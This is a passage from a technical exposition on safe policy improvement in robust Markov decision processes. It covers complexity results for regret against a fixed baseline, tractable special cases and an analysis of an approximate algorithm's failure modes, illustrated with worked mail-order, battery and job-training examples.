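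The theorems don't carry over directly to a fixed baseline. The proof is meant to compare two policies, but a planner who can choose any policy could combine parts of both. To prevent this, Engelen, Junges, Pérez and Suilen let nature redirect any forbidden action to a state with a very bad value. A policy that uses such an action has very high regret, because the best policy for that model avoids it. But if the policy is compared with a fixed baseline that takes the same action, both reach the bad state and the difference is 0. The planner can always copy the baseline, so the proof no longer distinguishes satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

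The preprint doesn't cover choosing a policy against a fixed baseline, but one of its lemmas supplies most of what is needed. The adaptation of that lemma below is original, so nobody has reviewed it.

The lemma splits each step of the process in two. The policy first selects an action, with a certain result, and the process then enters a state whose only action carries the uncertainty. One favoured policy gets duplicates of its actions, which lead to the same uncertain states but pay a bonus. The bonus is large enough to make the favoured policy, with its bonuses, the best policy under every model. Its payments continue after the process has ended, so their total value, Λ, doesn't depend on nature's picks. (The charge in the 2016 proof lacked this property.)

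We now favour the consistency policy and use the clause policy without bonuses as the baseline. No candidate can outperform the favoured policy under any model, so the largest guaranteed improvement is Λ minus the largest shortfall from the original comparison. This improvement is Λ − 2 if the formula is satisfiable and at least Λ − 2 + 1/n if it isn't. Computing the largest guaranteed improvement over a fixed baseline is therefore coNP-hard for (s,a)-rectangular sets.

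In this construction, the best policy is obvious and only its guarantee is hard to compute. Choosing the best policy also becomes hard if the planner can take a sure payment of Λ − 1 + 1/(2n) at the start instead of entering the process. Nature can always let the baseline pass the clause check by giving variables inconsistent values, so the baseline may return 1. The payment's guaranteed improvement is then Λ − 2 + 1/(2n), which lies between the two possible guarantees of the favoured policy. The planner should therefore take the payment if the formula is satisfiable and refuse it otherwise. Randomizing doesn't help, because the same model is the worst one for both options. An algorithm that always found the best policy would therefore decide satisfiability.

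The wrong decision makes little difference here, since the two options differ by at most 1, while Λ is about 455 when H is 30. The argument shows that finding the exact optimum is hard, but leaves open whether a planner can efficiently find a policy whose guarantee is close to the best.

The preprint's upper bound applies unchanged because its encoding of the search as a claim about real numbers allows a fixed comparison policy. Choosing the best policy against a baseline is therefore in ∃∀ℝ. The hardness result for a single sum of square roots also holds for a fixed baseline, with the same bonuses. The result for two sums relies on the best policy changing with the model, and neither the preprint nor this adaptation shows whether it holds for a fixed baseline.

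## Versions of the problem that can be solved exactly

The hardness proofs rely on uncertain transitions that both policies use and after which the policies act differently. Some applications have no such transitions, so standard methods can solve them exactly. The following conditions are worth checking for before turning to an approximation.

| Condition | What the analyst can compute efficiently |
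|---|---|
| The baseline's transitions are known | The best policy |
| Two given policies share no uncertain choice | The guaranteed improvement of one over the other |
| Only the rewards are uncertain | The best policy |
| Each decision affects only its own outcome, with separate uncertainty for each context | The best policy, one context at a time |

### A baseline with known transitions

Suppose that the error bound e(s, π_B(s)) is 0 in every state, so that the analyst knows exactly what happens under the baseline. Petrik and colleagues show that the problem then becomes an ordinary robust MDP. The proof is short. All the models in Ξ agree on every transition that the baseline can make, so the baseline has the same return c under all of them. Therefore

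max_π min_ξ [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] = max_π min_ξ ρ(π, ξ) − c

and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

The mail-order firm is in this position if only heavy contact is uncertain. When the chance of staying is between 0.4 and 0.6, heavy contact earns at least 20.45 and light contact earns 20, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.45. The firm doesn't need to consider randomized policies, because ordinary robust MDPs of this kind have deterministic solutions. The usual test with separate bounds also becomes exact, because the baseline's best and worst returns are equal.

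The proof only requires the baseline's return to be constant, which can hold even if some of its transitions are uncertain. For example, the firm may not know which of two loyalty tiers its customers will move into, but this doesn't affect the baseline's return if it earns the same from both. An analyst can test for this by checking whether the baseline's largest and smallest returns over Ξ, both easy to compute, are equal.

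If the baseline's best and worst returns differ by a small amount w, solving the ordinary robust MDP gives a policy whose guaranteed improvement is within w of the largest possible. Let V be the largest worst-case return of any policy. The robust policy's guaranteed improvement is at least V minus the baseline's best return. No policy's guaranteed improvement exceeds V minus the baseline's worst return, because under the model that is worst for that policy, the policy returns at most V and the baseline returns at least its worst. These two limits differ by w. With 8,000 months of light contact on record and an exactly known standing offer, the 2016 error bound puts the return of light contact between about 19.5 and 20.5, so the firm would give up at most 1 per customer.

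Petrik and colleagues state that this kind of robust MDP can be solved in polynomial time. Suilen and Pérez (2026) make the claim precise in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*. They prove that robust policy iteration finds an exact solution in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed and the uncertainty sets are described by linear inequalities, which includes sets built from L1 bounds. The algorithm computes the worst-case values of the current policy, uses them to switch to better actions, and repeats until no switch helps.

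The discount factor has to be fixed because the limit on the number of rounds grows as γ approaches 1. If γ is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm for this whole class of sets would also solve parity games, two-player games on graphs with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

In practice the algorithm needs far fewer rounds than the limit. Suilen and Pérez tested it on robust MDPs that measure how differently two states of another MDP behave. For a problem with 10,000 states and γ = 0.9, the upper limit from their theorem is tens of billions of rounds, but the algorithm needed seven or eight. It took about six and a half minutes, compared with 88 minutes for a method based on repeated value updates. With 160,000 states, the algorithm ran out of memory while evaluating its first policy, and the slower method timed out after two hours.

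For sets built from L1 bounds, the number of arithmetic operations need not depend on how many digits the inputs have, again with γ fixed. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, improve the known limits on that number. They also write the robust MDP as one linear program, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear constraints. Their framework allows uncertain rewards, even rewards linked to the transitions of the same state-action pair. The reduction to a robust MDP therefore still works if a new action's profit is uncertain, provided the analyst knows the baseline's rewards.

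### Two policies with no uncertain choice in common

If a given candidate policy shares no uncertain state-action pair with the baseline, its guaranteed improvement is exactly its worst return minus the baseline's best return, and the two returns can be computed separately. A pair counts as shared only if each policy can reach the pair's state under some model in the set and takes the action there with positive probability.

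For example, suppose the standing offer is known exactly, but the chance of staying active is between 0.7 and 0.8 under light contact and between 0.4 and 0.6 under heavy contact. Light contact returns at most 21.43, and heavy contact returns at least 20.45. The guaranteed improvement of heavy contact over light contact is therefore −0.97, and a single model attains it, with a chance of 0.8 under light contact and 0.4 under heavy contact.

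Each of the two returns is the solution of a linear program. For heavy contact, the program maximizes v(active) + v(lapsed) subject to

v(active) ≤ 9 + 0.8 × [ p v(active) + (1 − p) v(lapsed) ] for every p from 0.4 to 0.6

v(lapsed) ≤ 0.8 × [ 0.25 v(active) + 0.75 v(lapsed) ]

The first line represents infinitely many constraints, but its right-hand side is linear in p, so imposing it at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 is enough. The solution is v(active) = 20.45 and v(lapsed) = 10.23. The baseline's best return comes from the same kind of program with the inequalities reversed and the sum minimized.

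With many possible next states, an L1 set can have too many corners to list. Suilen and Pérez instead describe the set with one extra variable per next state, for the size of the error in that state's probability, and require these sizes to sum to at most e(s, a). Linear programming duality then replaces the infinite family of constraints with a few constraints on some additional variables. The resulting program grows only polynomially with the problem, so a fixed policy can be evaluated in polynomial time even if the discount factor is part of the input.

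This makes it easy to check a candidate, but not necessarily to choose one. If every state would still have an action, an analyst could delete all the baseline's uncertain actions and solve the remaining robust MDP. This gives the best policy that shares no uncertain choice with the baseline, but a policy that shares one may be better. In the earlier example where only a randomized policy helps, deleting the baseline's uncertain action a₁ would rule out the even mixture and leave only a₂, which doesn't guarantee any improvement.

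### Uncertain rewards and known transitions

If only the rewards are uncertain, solving a linear program gives the best policy against a fixed baseline. A firm may face this case when it has a good model of when customers leave but a poor one of how much they spend.

Let u(s, a) be the part of the state occupancy u(s) in which the policy takes action a. These shares of discounted time don't depend on the rewards, so the return is linear in the rewards:

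ρ(π, r) = Σ u(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

A set of non-negative numbers u(s, a) belongs to some policy exactly when it satisfies a balance equation for every state:

Σₐ u(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′)

where the last sum runs over all state-action pairs (s′, a′). The left-hand side is the time spent in s, and the right-hand side is the time that enters it, from the start or from other states. To recover the policy from u, the analyst divides each u(s, a) by the total for its state. (A state with a total of 0 is never visited, so any action will do there.)

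Suppose that the possible rewards are all the vectors r with Fr ≥ g, where F and g are known and the set is bounded and not empty. Let u_B be the baseline's shares. For a given u, nature's problem is

minimize (u − u_B) · r subject to Fr ≥ g

Multiplying each constraint by a non-negative number y and adding the results gives yᵀFr ≥ yᵀg. If the multipliers satisfy Fᵀy = u − u_B, the left-hand side is exactly what nature is minimizing, so yᵀg is a lower bound on it. By linear programming duality, the best such bound equals the minimum. The analyst can therefore replace nature's minimization with a maximization over y and solve for u and y together:

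maximize gᵀy / (1 − γ)

subject to Fᵀy = u − u_B, y ≥ 0, u ≥ 0 and the balance equations

This program is linear in u and y. The same approach fails when the transitions are uncertain, because the shares u then depend on nature's choice.

In the mail-order example, let l and h be the monthly profits from an active customer under light and heavy contact, and let all the transition probabilities equal their estimates. If u_L and u_H are the shares of time under light and heavy contact, the balance equations reduce to 1.5u_L + 2u_H = 1. Light contact alone gives u_L = 2/3, so each unit of time under heavy contact displaces 4/3 units under light contact. The improvement is

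5u_H × (h − 4l/3)

The firm is sure that l is between 5.5 and 6.5 and that heavy contact brings in between 2.5 and 3.5 more per active month. The two constraints that matter are h − l ≥ 2.5 and −l ≥ −6.5. Matching the coefficients of h and l requires multipliers of u_H and u_H/3, so the objective is

5 × [ 2.5u_H − 6.5u_H/3 ] = 1.67u_H

The largest possible u_H is 0.5, which means always using heavy contact. This policy's guaranteed improvement is 0.83, the minimum, which occurs at l = 6.5 and h = 9.

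The link between the two profits is essential here. Without it, the firm's assumptions would let l range from 5.5 to 6.5 and h from 8 to 10 independently. Then l = 6.5 could occur together with h = 8, and heavy contact would lose 1.67. Linear links between rewards add almost no computation, unlike links between transitions, so an analyst should include all the links that the evidence supports.

If the rewards do vary independently, each within d(s, a) of its estimate r̂(s, a), the worst-case improvement has a simple form:

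Σ [ (u − u_B) r̂ − d |u − u_B| ] / (1 − γ)

The objective penalizes every change from how the baseline policy divides its time, and the penalty is larger where the rewards are less certain.

The best policy may still be randomized. Suppose a firm that now earns nothing can run either of two campaigns for a single month. Each campaign could return anything from −1 to 3, but the firm knows the two returns add to 2. Choosing either campaign outright could lose 1, while choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives an expected gain of exactly 1.

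A fixed baseline makes this problem much easier than minimizing regret against the best policy, which Xu and Mannor proved NP-hard under uncertain rewards. The best policy depends on the rewards, so its return is a maximum of linear functions of them. Finding the worst-case rewards therefore means maximizing a convex function, which can have many local maxima. With a fixed baseline, the function to maximize is linear in the rewards.

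### Decisions with only one step

A training agency decides whether to offer each applicant a place, and its decision about one applicant doesn't affect who applies next. Its records may be misleading because motivated people are more likely to enrol and would also earn more without training. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) studies how to choose a treatment rule from such records. One of its objectives is to maximize the worst-case improvement over a baseline rule, where both rules are evaluated under the same unknown effects.

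Let π(x) be the probability of treating a person with recorded characteristics x, and let τ(x) be the average effect of treatment on such people. The improvement over a baseline π₀ is the average of

[ π(x) − π₀(x) ] × τ(x)

Suppose that τ(x) can be anywhere from τ⁻(x) to τ⁺(x), independently for each x. If a rule treats a group more often than the baseline does, nature chooses τ⁻(x), and if it treats the group less often, nature chooses τ⁺(x). The problem then splits into one small problem for each group:

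- If τ⁻(x) is at least 0, treat everyone in the group.
- If τ⁺(x) is at most 0, treat nobody in the group.
- If the interval has 0 strictly inside it, do what the baseline does.

In the last case, any departure from the baseline could do harm. The rule therefore improves on the baseline where the evidence is clear and follows it elsewhere.

Jin and colleagues obtain the intervals from a sensitivity parameter Λ. They assume that unrecorded factors can multiply or divide a person's odds of treatment, as predicted from the recorded characteristics alone, by at most Λ. With Λ = 1, unrecorded factors do not affect these odds.

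Suppose half the people in a group received training, and a third of them now earn $10,000, a third $20,000 and a third $30,000. Their average is $20,000. Nobody knows what the other half would have earned with training, but Λ = 2 means that each earnings level would be between half and twice as common among them. In the worst case, $10,000 would be twice as common and the other two levels half as common, so the other half would average $15,000 and the whole group $17,500. By the same reasoning, the whole group would average $22,500 in the best case. If the untrained half has the same spread of earnings around an average of m, the whole group would average between m − $2,500 and m + $2,500 without training. The effect of training is therefore between $15,000 − m and $25,000 − m.

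| Average earnings of the untrained half | Interval for the effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3,000 to $13,000 | train everyone |
| $18,000 | −$3,000 to $7,000 | keep the baseline |
| $28,000 | −$13,000 to −$3,000 | train nobody |

The decision for the group in the middle row depends on the objective. A rule that maximizes worst-case earnings would train everyone in the group, because the worst case is $17,500 with training and $15,500 without. A rule that minimizes regret against the best rule would train a random 70% of the group, because training could raise earnings by up to $7,000 or lower them by up to $3,000. Only regret against the baseline depends on what the agency does now.

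The agency can decide separately for each group only if it is free to choose any rule. A limited budget or a requirement that the rule be simple links the decisions, so the agency has to search over whole permitted rules. Deciding separately can also miss an improvement if the effects are linked. For example, if the agency knows that the average effect across two equally large groups is at least $1,000, training both groups is safe even if each group's interval contains 0. When the links are linear, the linear program for uncertain rewards finds such improvements, because a treatment effect in a one-step problem is a difference in reward.

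In real data, the interval endpoints are estimates. Jin and colleagues prove that the learned rule's expected shortfall in worst-case improvement shrinks as the sample grows. This result is weaker than a guarantee that the learned rule is safe with probability 1 − δ.

Jin and colleagues applied their method to the records of 9,223 applicants in the National Job Training Partnership Act study, an American experiment that randomly assigned eligibility for training. About 23% of the applicants did not follow their assignment, so unrecorded factors may have influenced who took part. With no training as the baseline and Λ = 1, the learned rule trained nearly everyone. At Λ = 1.5 and above, it trained almost nobody, because the lower end of the interval was below 0 for nearly all applicants. Jin and colleagues chose 2.5 as their preferred value for this rule by comparing their lower bounds with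 bounds based on the random assignment. The rule trained so few people at the higher values because the baseline was to train nobody. If the baseline had been to train everyone, the unrestricted version of the rule would have trained every applicant whose interval contained 0.

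## The approximate algorithm that treats the baseline's transitions as known

When the baseline's transitions are known exactly, minimizing robust regret only requires solving an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm treats the transitions as known even when they aren't, and solves the resulting robust MDP. The algorithm is fast and can find improvements that more conservative methods miss, but the new policy may be worse than the baseline.

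### The steps

The algorithm takes the nominal model P̂, a deterministic baseline policy π_B and the error function e.

1. For the baseline's action in each state, set the error bound to zero: ẽ(s, π_B(s)) = 0.
2. For every other action, keep the original bound: ẽ(s, a) = e(s, a).
3. Let Ξ̃ be the set of all models within ẽ of P̂. Find the policy π̃ with the largest worst-case return over Ξ̃.

As printed, the last step maximizes the worst-case improvement over the baseline. A referee of Petrik and colleagues' conference paper pointed out that the baseline's return is the same under every model in Ξ̃, so dropping it from the objective doesn't change the resulting policy.

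The first step removes the uncertainty about every baseline action. These actions include all the state-action pairs that both policies use, and uncertainty about those pairs is the source of the hardness in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They also include actions that only the baseline uses.

The robust MDP that the algorithm solves has a deterministic solution, so the algorithm never needs to randomize and can miss improvements that only a randomized policy guarantees. In the earlier example where an even mixture of a₁ and a₂ guarantees a gain of 1/2, the algorithm picks whichever of the two looks better under the nominal model. Either choice is safe but guarantees no gain.

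### One robust update by hand

Solving the robust MDP involves repeatedly computing the worst expected value of the next state for each state-action pair. With an L1 bound of e, nature can move a total probability of at most e/2 from some next states to others. In the worst case, it moves all of this to the next state with the lowest value, taking it first from the state with the highest value, then from the second highest, and so on.

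Suppose an action leads to a regular customer worth 50, an occasional customer worth 30 or a lapsed customer worth 10, with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Error bound | Regular (50) | Occasional (30) | Lapsed (10) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 28 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 14 |
| 1.6 or more | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

With a bound of 0.4, nature moves 0.2 from regular to lapsed, and the expected value falls by 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 8. With a bound of 1.2, it can move 0.6. Only 0.5 of this can come from regular customers, so the other 0.1 comes from occasional customers. The analyst multiplies the resulting expected value by γ, adds the action's reward, and then compares the actions.

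If the analyst has no list of permitted next states, nature can move probability to the worst state in the whole MDP. Even a small error bound can then make an action look very bad.

The same procedure in reverse gives the best expected value. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) describes this version, which moves probability equal to half the error bound from the lowest-valued next states to the highest-valued one. The analyst needs this version to compute the baseline's best return. Both versions require little computation beyond sorting the states by value. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) gives methods for robust updates that take only slightly longer than ordinary ones.

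### Falling back on the baseline where data are thin

The algorithm uses the estimated value of the baseline's action and the worst-case value of every other action. It therefore picks another action only if that action's estimated advantage is large enough to make up for its uncertainty.

For the mail-order firm, light contact makes an active customer worth 20 and a lapsed customer worth 10. Suppose the firm considers heavy contact for one month, followed by light contact. The estimated chance of staying active is 0.5, so the estimated value is 9 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10) = 21.

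| Error bound for heavy contact | Worst chance of staying | Worst value of heavy contact | Value of light contact | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 20.6 | 20 | heavy |
| 1.0 | 0 | 17 | 20 | light |

Both rows use the same estimates but different amounts of evidence. By the 2016 error formula with δ = 0.05, a bound of 0.1 requires about 1,100 trial customers and a bound of 1.0 requires 11. The choice changes at a bound of 0.25. With the tighter bound, an active customer is worth at least 21.43 if the firm uses heavy contact every month, so the repeated updates also settle on heavy contact.

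The algorithm makes this comparison separately in each state, so it can combine the two policies. A firm that has tested heavy contact thoroughly on one group of customers and barely on another will switch the first group to the new policy and keep the baseline for the second. Petrik and colleagues wanted this behaviour because existing methods either adopted a whole new policy or kept the whole baseline.

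The algorithm favors the baseline's action regardless of how well the firm knows that action. If a state has three records of the baseline's action and three of an alternative, the algorithm treats the first estimate as exact and the second as highly unreliable. This does no harm if the firm would have reached that state anyway, because copying the baseline there can't make it worse off. But the algorithm also uses the state's estimated value to decide whether to go there.

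The algorithm also needs a deterministic baseline. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) observe in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that if a baseline takes every action with nonzero probability, the first step sets every error to zero. The algorithm then solves the nominal model, which is the unsafe procedure that robust methods are supposed to replace.

### Two reasons for ignoring the baseline's errors

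Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for treating the baseline's transitions as known. The first is that the data often come from running the baseline, so the estimates of its transitions should be good.

This is convincing for states that the baseline visits often. But if the baseline spends 1% of its time in some state, ten thousand months of records contain only about 100 from that state. In a problem with five states and two actions, the error bound there is 0.42, and the algorithm replaces it with zero. What happens in such a rare state hardly affects the baseline's overall return, but a new policy might spend most of its time there.

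Data that come only from the baseline can give good estimates of its transitions, but they contain nothing about the other actions, so they can't be used to find a better policy. The approximation is most reasonable for data that come mainly from the baseline with some random exploration, as a referee noted. Petrik and colleagues' grid data don't fit this description, because their uniformly random policy samples the baseline's actions no more often than the others.

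The second reason is that transition probabilities often affect both policies in the same way, so errors in them largely cancel when one return is subtracted from the other. One referee found this unclear, but it is easy to make precise in a simple case. Suppose that the only uncertainty lies in what happens after some state x, that neither policy can visit x twice, and that both act alike from x onwards. Let D(π) be the probability that policy π reaches x, discounted for the time it takes to get there. The part of the improvement that depends on the uncertain value v(x) is

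[ D(π) − D(π_B) ] × v(x)

If both policies reach x equally often and equally early, an error in v(x) cancels completely. This happens in the two-state example of Petrik and colleagues, where both policies go straight to the uncertain state x₁ and the new one is better by 1 whatever happens there. The algorithm therefore finds that the new policy is better. If only the new policy reaches x, none of the error cancels.

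Most problems fall in between. In the earlier mail-order example with an uncertain standing offer, the return of light contact varied by 7.5 across the models, the return of heavy contact by 12, and the difference between them by 4.5. The algorithm would treat the offer as known and predict a gain of 2.5 from heavy contact, although the guaranteed improvement was 0.

Errors can also fail to cancel when two different actions depend on the same uncertain event. In the battery problem, the operator's decisions don't affect how prices move. Suppose that the price has an estimated chance of 0.5 of rising, with an error bound of 0.4, and that the battery will be worth 10 after a rise and 4 after a fall. The baseline's action earns nothing now, while an alternative earns 1 and leaves the battery in the same condition. The alternative is plainly better by 1. But the algorithm, as printed, values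 the baseline's action at 7 and the alternative at 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.8, so it keeps the baseline. It treats the price movement as known for one action and uncertain for the other. (The exact objective would also miss the gain if the uncertainty set let prices move differently for the two actions.)

### Where the safety proof fails

The proof that an exact solution is safe requires the true model P* to be in the uncertainty set. The baseline is one of the candidates in the algorithm's last step, so π̃ does at least as well as the baseline under every model in Ξ̃. But P* is in Ξ̃ only if the estimates for all the baseline's actions are exact.

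The estimated transitions are almost never exactly right. If the true chance of staying active under light contact is 0.75, even 8,000 records give an estimate of exactly 0.75 only about 1% of the time. Because Ξ̃ includes the nominal model, the result for Ξ̃ still guarantees that π̃ does at least as well as the baseline on the estimates, but it doesn't establish anything about the real system.

Because Ξ̃ is a subset of Ξ, the worst-case improvement that the algorithm computes, ζ̃, is at least as large as the improvement the policy guarantees across Ξ. An analyst who reports ζ̃ as a guarantee may therefore overstate the policy's improvement.

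A referee asked whether the approximation error has a bound when the baseline's transitions are uncertain. The published paper doesn't give one, but the inequality for a single policy from the earlier performance bound leads to one. (This derivation is original and nobody has reviewed it.) Suppose that P* is in Ξ, and let P′ be a model that equals P̂ for the baseline's actions and P* for all other actions. P′ is in Ξ̃, so π̃ improves on the baseline by at least ζ̃ under P′. Replacing P′ with P* changes only the transitions of baseline actions, each by at most e(s, π_B(s)). Therefore

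ρ(π̃, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) ≥ ζ̃ − γR_max / (1 − γ)² × [ E_B(π̃) + E(π_B) ]

Here E(π_B) is the baseline's average error, as before. E_B(π̃) is the same average for π̃, except that it counts only the time π̃ spends taking baseline actions. Both use the original error function e and the true model.

So small errors in the baseline's transitions can reduce the return only by a limited amount, but the bound is loose. Suppose the mail-order firm has 8,000 months of light contact, knows the standing offer exactly, and has an error bound of 0.1 for heavy contact. The algorithm recommends heavy contact with ζ̃ = 1.43. The error bound for light contact is 0.037, which makes the correction about 4.4, so the inequality still allows a loss of about 3. The switch is in fact safe, because light contact returns at most about 20.5 and heavy contact at least 21.43.

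### A policy that seeks out an overestimated state

A small example without discounting shows how the algorithm can lose money. In state x₀, the baseline ends the process with a payment of 0. Another action is known, by design, to lead to state x₁, where the baseline's action pays either +10 or −10. The estimated probability of +10 is 0.75 and the error bound is 1, so the true probability could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. Suppose it is 0.25.

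The algorithm sets the error in x₁ to zero and values that state at 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. The action that leads to x₁ has no error either, so the algorithm recommends it over ending with 0 and calculates a worst-case improvement of 5. The true return is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5.

Under the exact objective, the best choice is to keep the baseline. If the probability of +10 is p, going to x₁ gains 20p − 10, which is −5 in the worst case. Going there with probability x has a guaranteed improvement of −5x, which is largest at x = 0.

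The true model is in Ξ, so the uncertainty set doesn't cause the loss. Neither of the two reasons for the approximation holds here, because the baseline never goes from x₀ to x₁. Running it from x₀ therefore yields no records of x₁, and an error in the value of x₁ affects only the new policy. If the rewards are c and −c instead, the algorithm predicts a gain of c/2 but produces a loss of c/2, so the loss can be arbitrarily large.

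An error this large is unlikely in any one state, but it can be likely in at least one of many. Suppose that the estimate of 0.75 comes from three good outcomes in four trials, and the error bound of 1 comes from domain knowledge. If the true chance is 0.25, three or more good outcomes occur about 5% of the time. Now suppose that x₀ has 20 alternative actions, each leading to its own state like x₁, with four trials in each. The algorithm leaves the baseline if even one of these states has three or more good outcomes, which happens about 65% of the time. As with the optimal policy for a noisy model, the search favours states whose estimates are too high by chance. The algorithm protects against this for the actions that depart from the baseline, but not for the baseline actions that follow.

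### Accepting or rejecting a robust policy

Petrik and colleagues compare their algorithm with the safe but cautious method, which solves the ordinary robust MDP and then uses the separate-bounds test to accept or reject the solution. In the last example, that method assigns x₁ a value of −5 and keeps the baseline.

The test can reject a clear improvement when the new policy and the baseline share uncertain choices. Suppose the mail-order firm has two equally large groups of customers, A and B, with the same estimates. In group A, the error bound for heavy contact is 0.1 and the other estimates are exact. In group B, the bound is 1.0 for heavy contact and 0.2 for light contact, and the estimate for the standing offer is exact.

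| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust policy | heavy contact | light contact | |
| Its worst return | 21.43 | 17.65 | 19.54 |
| Baseline's best return | 20 | 23.08 | 21.54 |

The robust policy fails the test by 2, so the firm keeps light contact for everyone. But the two policies treat group B identically, so the uncertainty there can't make one better than the other. The robust policy is certain to gain at least 1.43 per customer in group A, or 0.71 on average. The approximate algorithm chooses this policy and achieves the gain. In this example the firm could avoid the problem by testing each group separately, but that doesn't work when customers can move between groups.

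The test can be too strict to accept any new policy. Laroche and colleagues report that it always failed in their experiments, so a user who followed it would always have kept the baseline.

Neither the approximate algorithm nor solving the ordinary robust MDP and skipping the test has a safety guarantee, but the two make opposite mistakes. The ordinary robust MDP is pessimistic about the baseline's actions too, so its solution may replace a good but uncertain baseline with something worse. Suppose the last example is reversed, so that the baseline goes to x₁ and the alternative ends the process with 0, and that the estimate of 0.75 is correct. The baseline's value in the robust MDP is −5, so the solution is the alternative, which returns 0 when the baseline's true return is 5.

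| Situation | Approximate algorithm | Robust MDP without the test | Robust MDP with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies enter the uncertain state, and the new one earns 1 more | gains 1 | gains 1 | keeps the baseline |
| Only the new policy enters it, and its estimated value is too high | loses 5 | keeps the baseline | keeps the baseline |
| Only the baseline enters it, and its estimated value is correct | keeps the baseline | loses 5 | keeps the baseline |

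The approximate algorithm can also go wrong in the last situation if the estimate is too low. If the estimated probability is 0.25 and the true one is 0.75, the algorithm values the baseline at −5 and switches to the alternative, losing 5.

### Which method to use

The approximate algorithm and the accept-or-reject method are exact if the baseline's transitions really are known. As those transitions become more uncertain, the approximate algorithm does not account for the growing risk, while the accept-or-reject test becomes harder to pass.

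The accept-or-reject method is the better choice when a loss would be unacceptable, as in a hospital, or when the baseline's return is nearly certain. An analyst can judge in advance whether any new policy has a realistic chance of passing by computing the gap between the baseline's best and worst returns. To pass, a new policy must beat the baseline by more than this gap under the model that is worst for the baseline. With 8,000 months of light contact and an exact standing offer, the gap is about 1, and heavy contact passes with an error bound of 0.1. With a few hundred months of records, the gap would be several times larger, and heavy contact would fail.

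The approximate algorithm makes more sense when the baseline's return is quite uncertain but most of the uncertainty concerns states that the old and new policies visit about equally often, typically because the new policy changes only one step of a long process. The algorithm also suits a firm that can start with a few customers and reverse the change if profits fall. It is a poor choice when the new policy would lead to states that the baseline rarely visits, because it relies on the baseline's estimated performance in those states, even if few records support the estimate.

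## Checking a candidate policy and searching for a better one

The approximate algorithm ignores errors in the baseline's transitions. Before using the resulting policy, the firm therefore has to check its guaranteed improvement on the baseline across the full uncertainty set Ξ, which includes those errors. Computing this improvement exactly is hard in general, but the firm only needs to know whether it is below 0, and bounds can often determine this.

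### Upper and lower bounds

Evaluating the candidate under any single model in Ξ gives an upper bound on its guaranteed improvement. If the candidate's return is 3 lower than the baseline's under some model, its guaranteed improvement is at most −3. But beating the baseline under a thousand models doesn't show that the candidate beats it under the others. Proving that the candidate is safe requires a lower bound that holds for every model in Ξ.

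| Lower bound | Upper bound | What the analyst knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | the policy is safe if the true model is in Ξ |
| below 0 | below 0 | the data don't guarantee safety, and more computation won't help |
| below 0 | 0 or more | nothing yet |

In the second case the candidate may still beat the baseline under the true model.

The simplest lower bound, which the usual test relies on, is the candidate's worst return minus the baseline's best return. This bound can be far too low when the two policies share actions with uncertain outcomes.

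### The performance-difference identity

A better bound comes from writing the improvement as a sum over the states where the policies differ. Fix a model ξ, and let v and v_B be the value functions of the candidate and the baseline under it. The advantage of the candidate's action in state s is the gain from taking that action once and following the baseline afterwards:

A(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ ξ(s′ | s, π(s)) v_B(s′) − v_B(s)

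For a randomized candidate, A(s) is the average over its actions. Subtracting v_B from the candidate's value equation and regrouping gives

v − v_B = A + γP(v − v_B)

where P is the matrix of the candidate's transition probabilities under ξ. The difference in value is therefore the advantage now plus the discounted difference from the next state onwards. Unrolling the equation and averaging over the starting states gives the identity

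ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) = Σ u(s) A(s) / (1 − γ)

where u(s) is the candidate's state occupancy under ξ. If both policies take the same action in a state, its advantage is 0, because v_B satisfies the baseline's own value equation. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, credit the identity to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford.

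In the two-state example of Petrik and colleagues, the policies differ only in x₀, where the new action pays 1 instead of 0 and both actions lead to x₁. The advantage in x₀ is

1 + γ v_B(x₁) − [0 + γ v_B(x₁)] = 1

The process visits x₀ exactly once, at the start, so the improvement is exactly 1 under every model. The separate bounds gave −19.

The uncertainty in states where the policies agree doesn't always cancel like this, because it can still affect v_B and u. In the earlier mail-order example with an uncertain standing offer, a lapsed customer returns with a probability q between 0 and 0.5, and the other rows of the table are exact. The advantage of heavy contact for an active customer is

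3 − 0.2 × [v_B(active) − v_B(lapsed)]

Let g be the gap in the square brackets. Subtracting the baseline's two value equations gives g = 6 + 0.8 × (0.75 − q) × g, so g = 6 / (0.4 + 0.8q). The gap is between 7.5 and 15, so the advantage is between 0 and 1.5. Heavy contact is therefore safe, even though subtracting the separate bounds gives 15 − 22.5 = −7.5.

With more states, an analyst can turn the identity into a general lower bound in three steps. (This recipe is original, so nobody has reviewed it.)

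1. Compute the baseline's lowest and highest value in every state over all models in Ξ.
2. Use these ranges to find a number a(s) that the advantage never falls below. Where the policies agree, a(s) is 0.
3. Treat a(s) as the reward in state s and compute the candidate's worst-case return.

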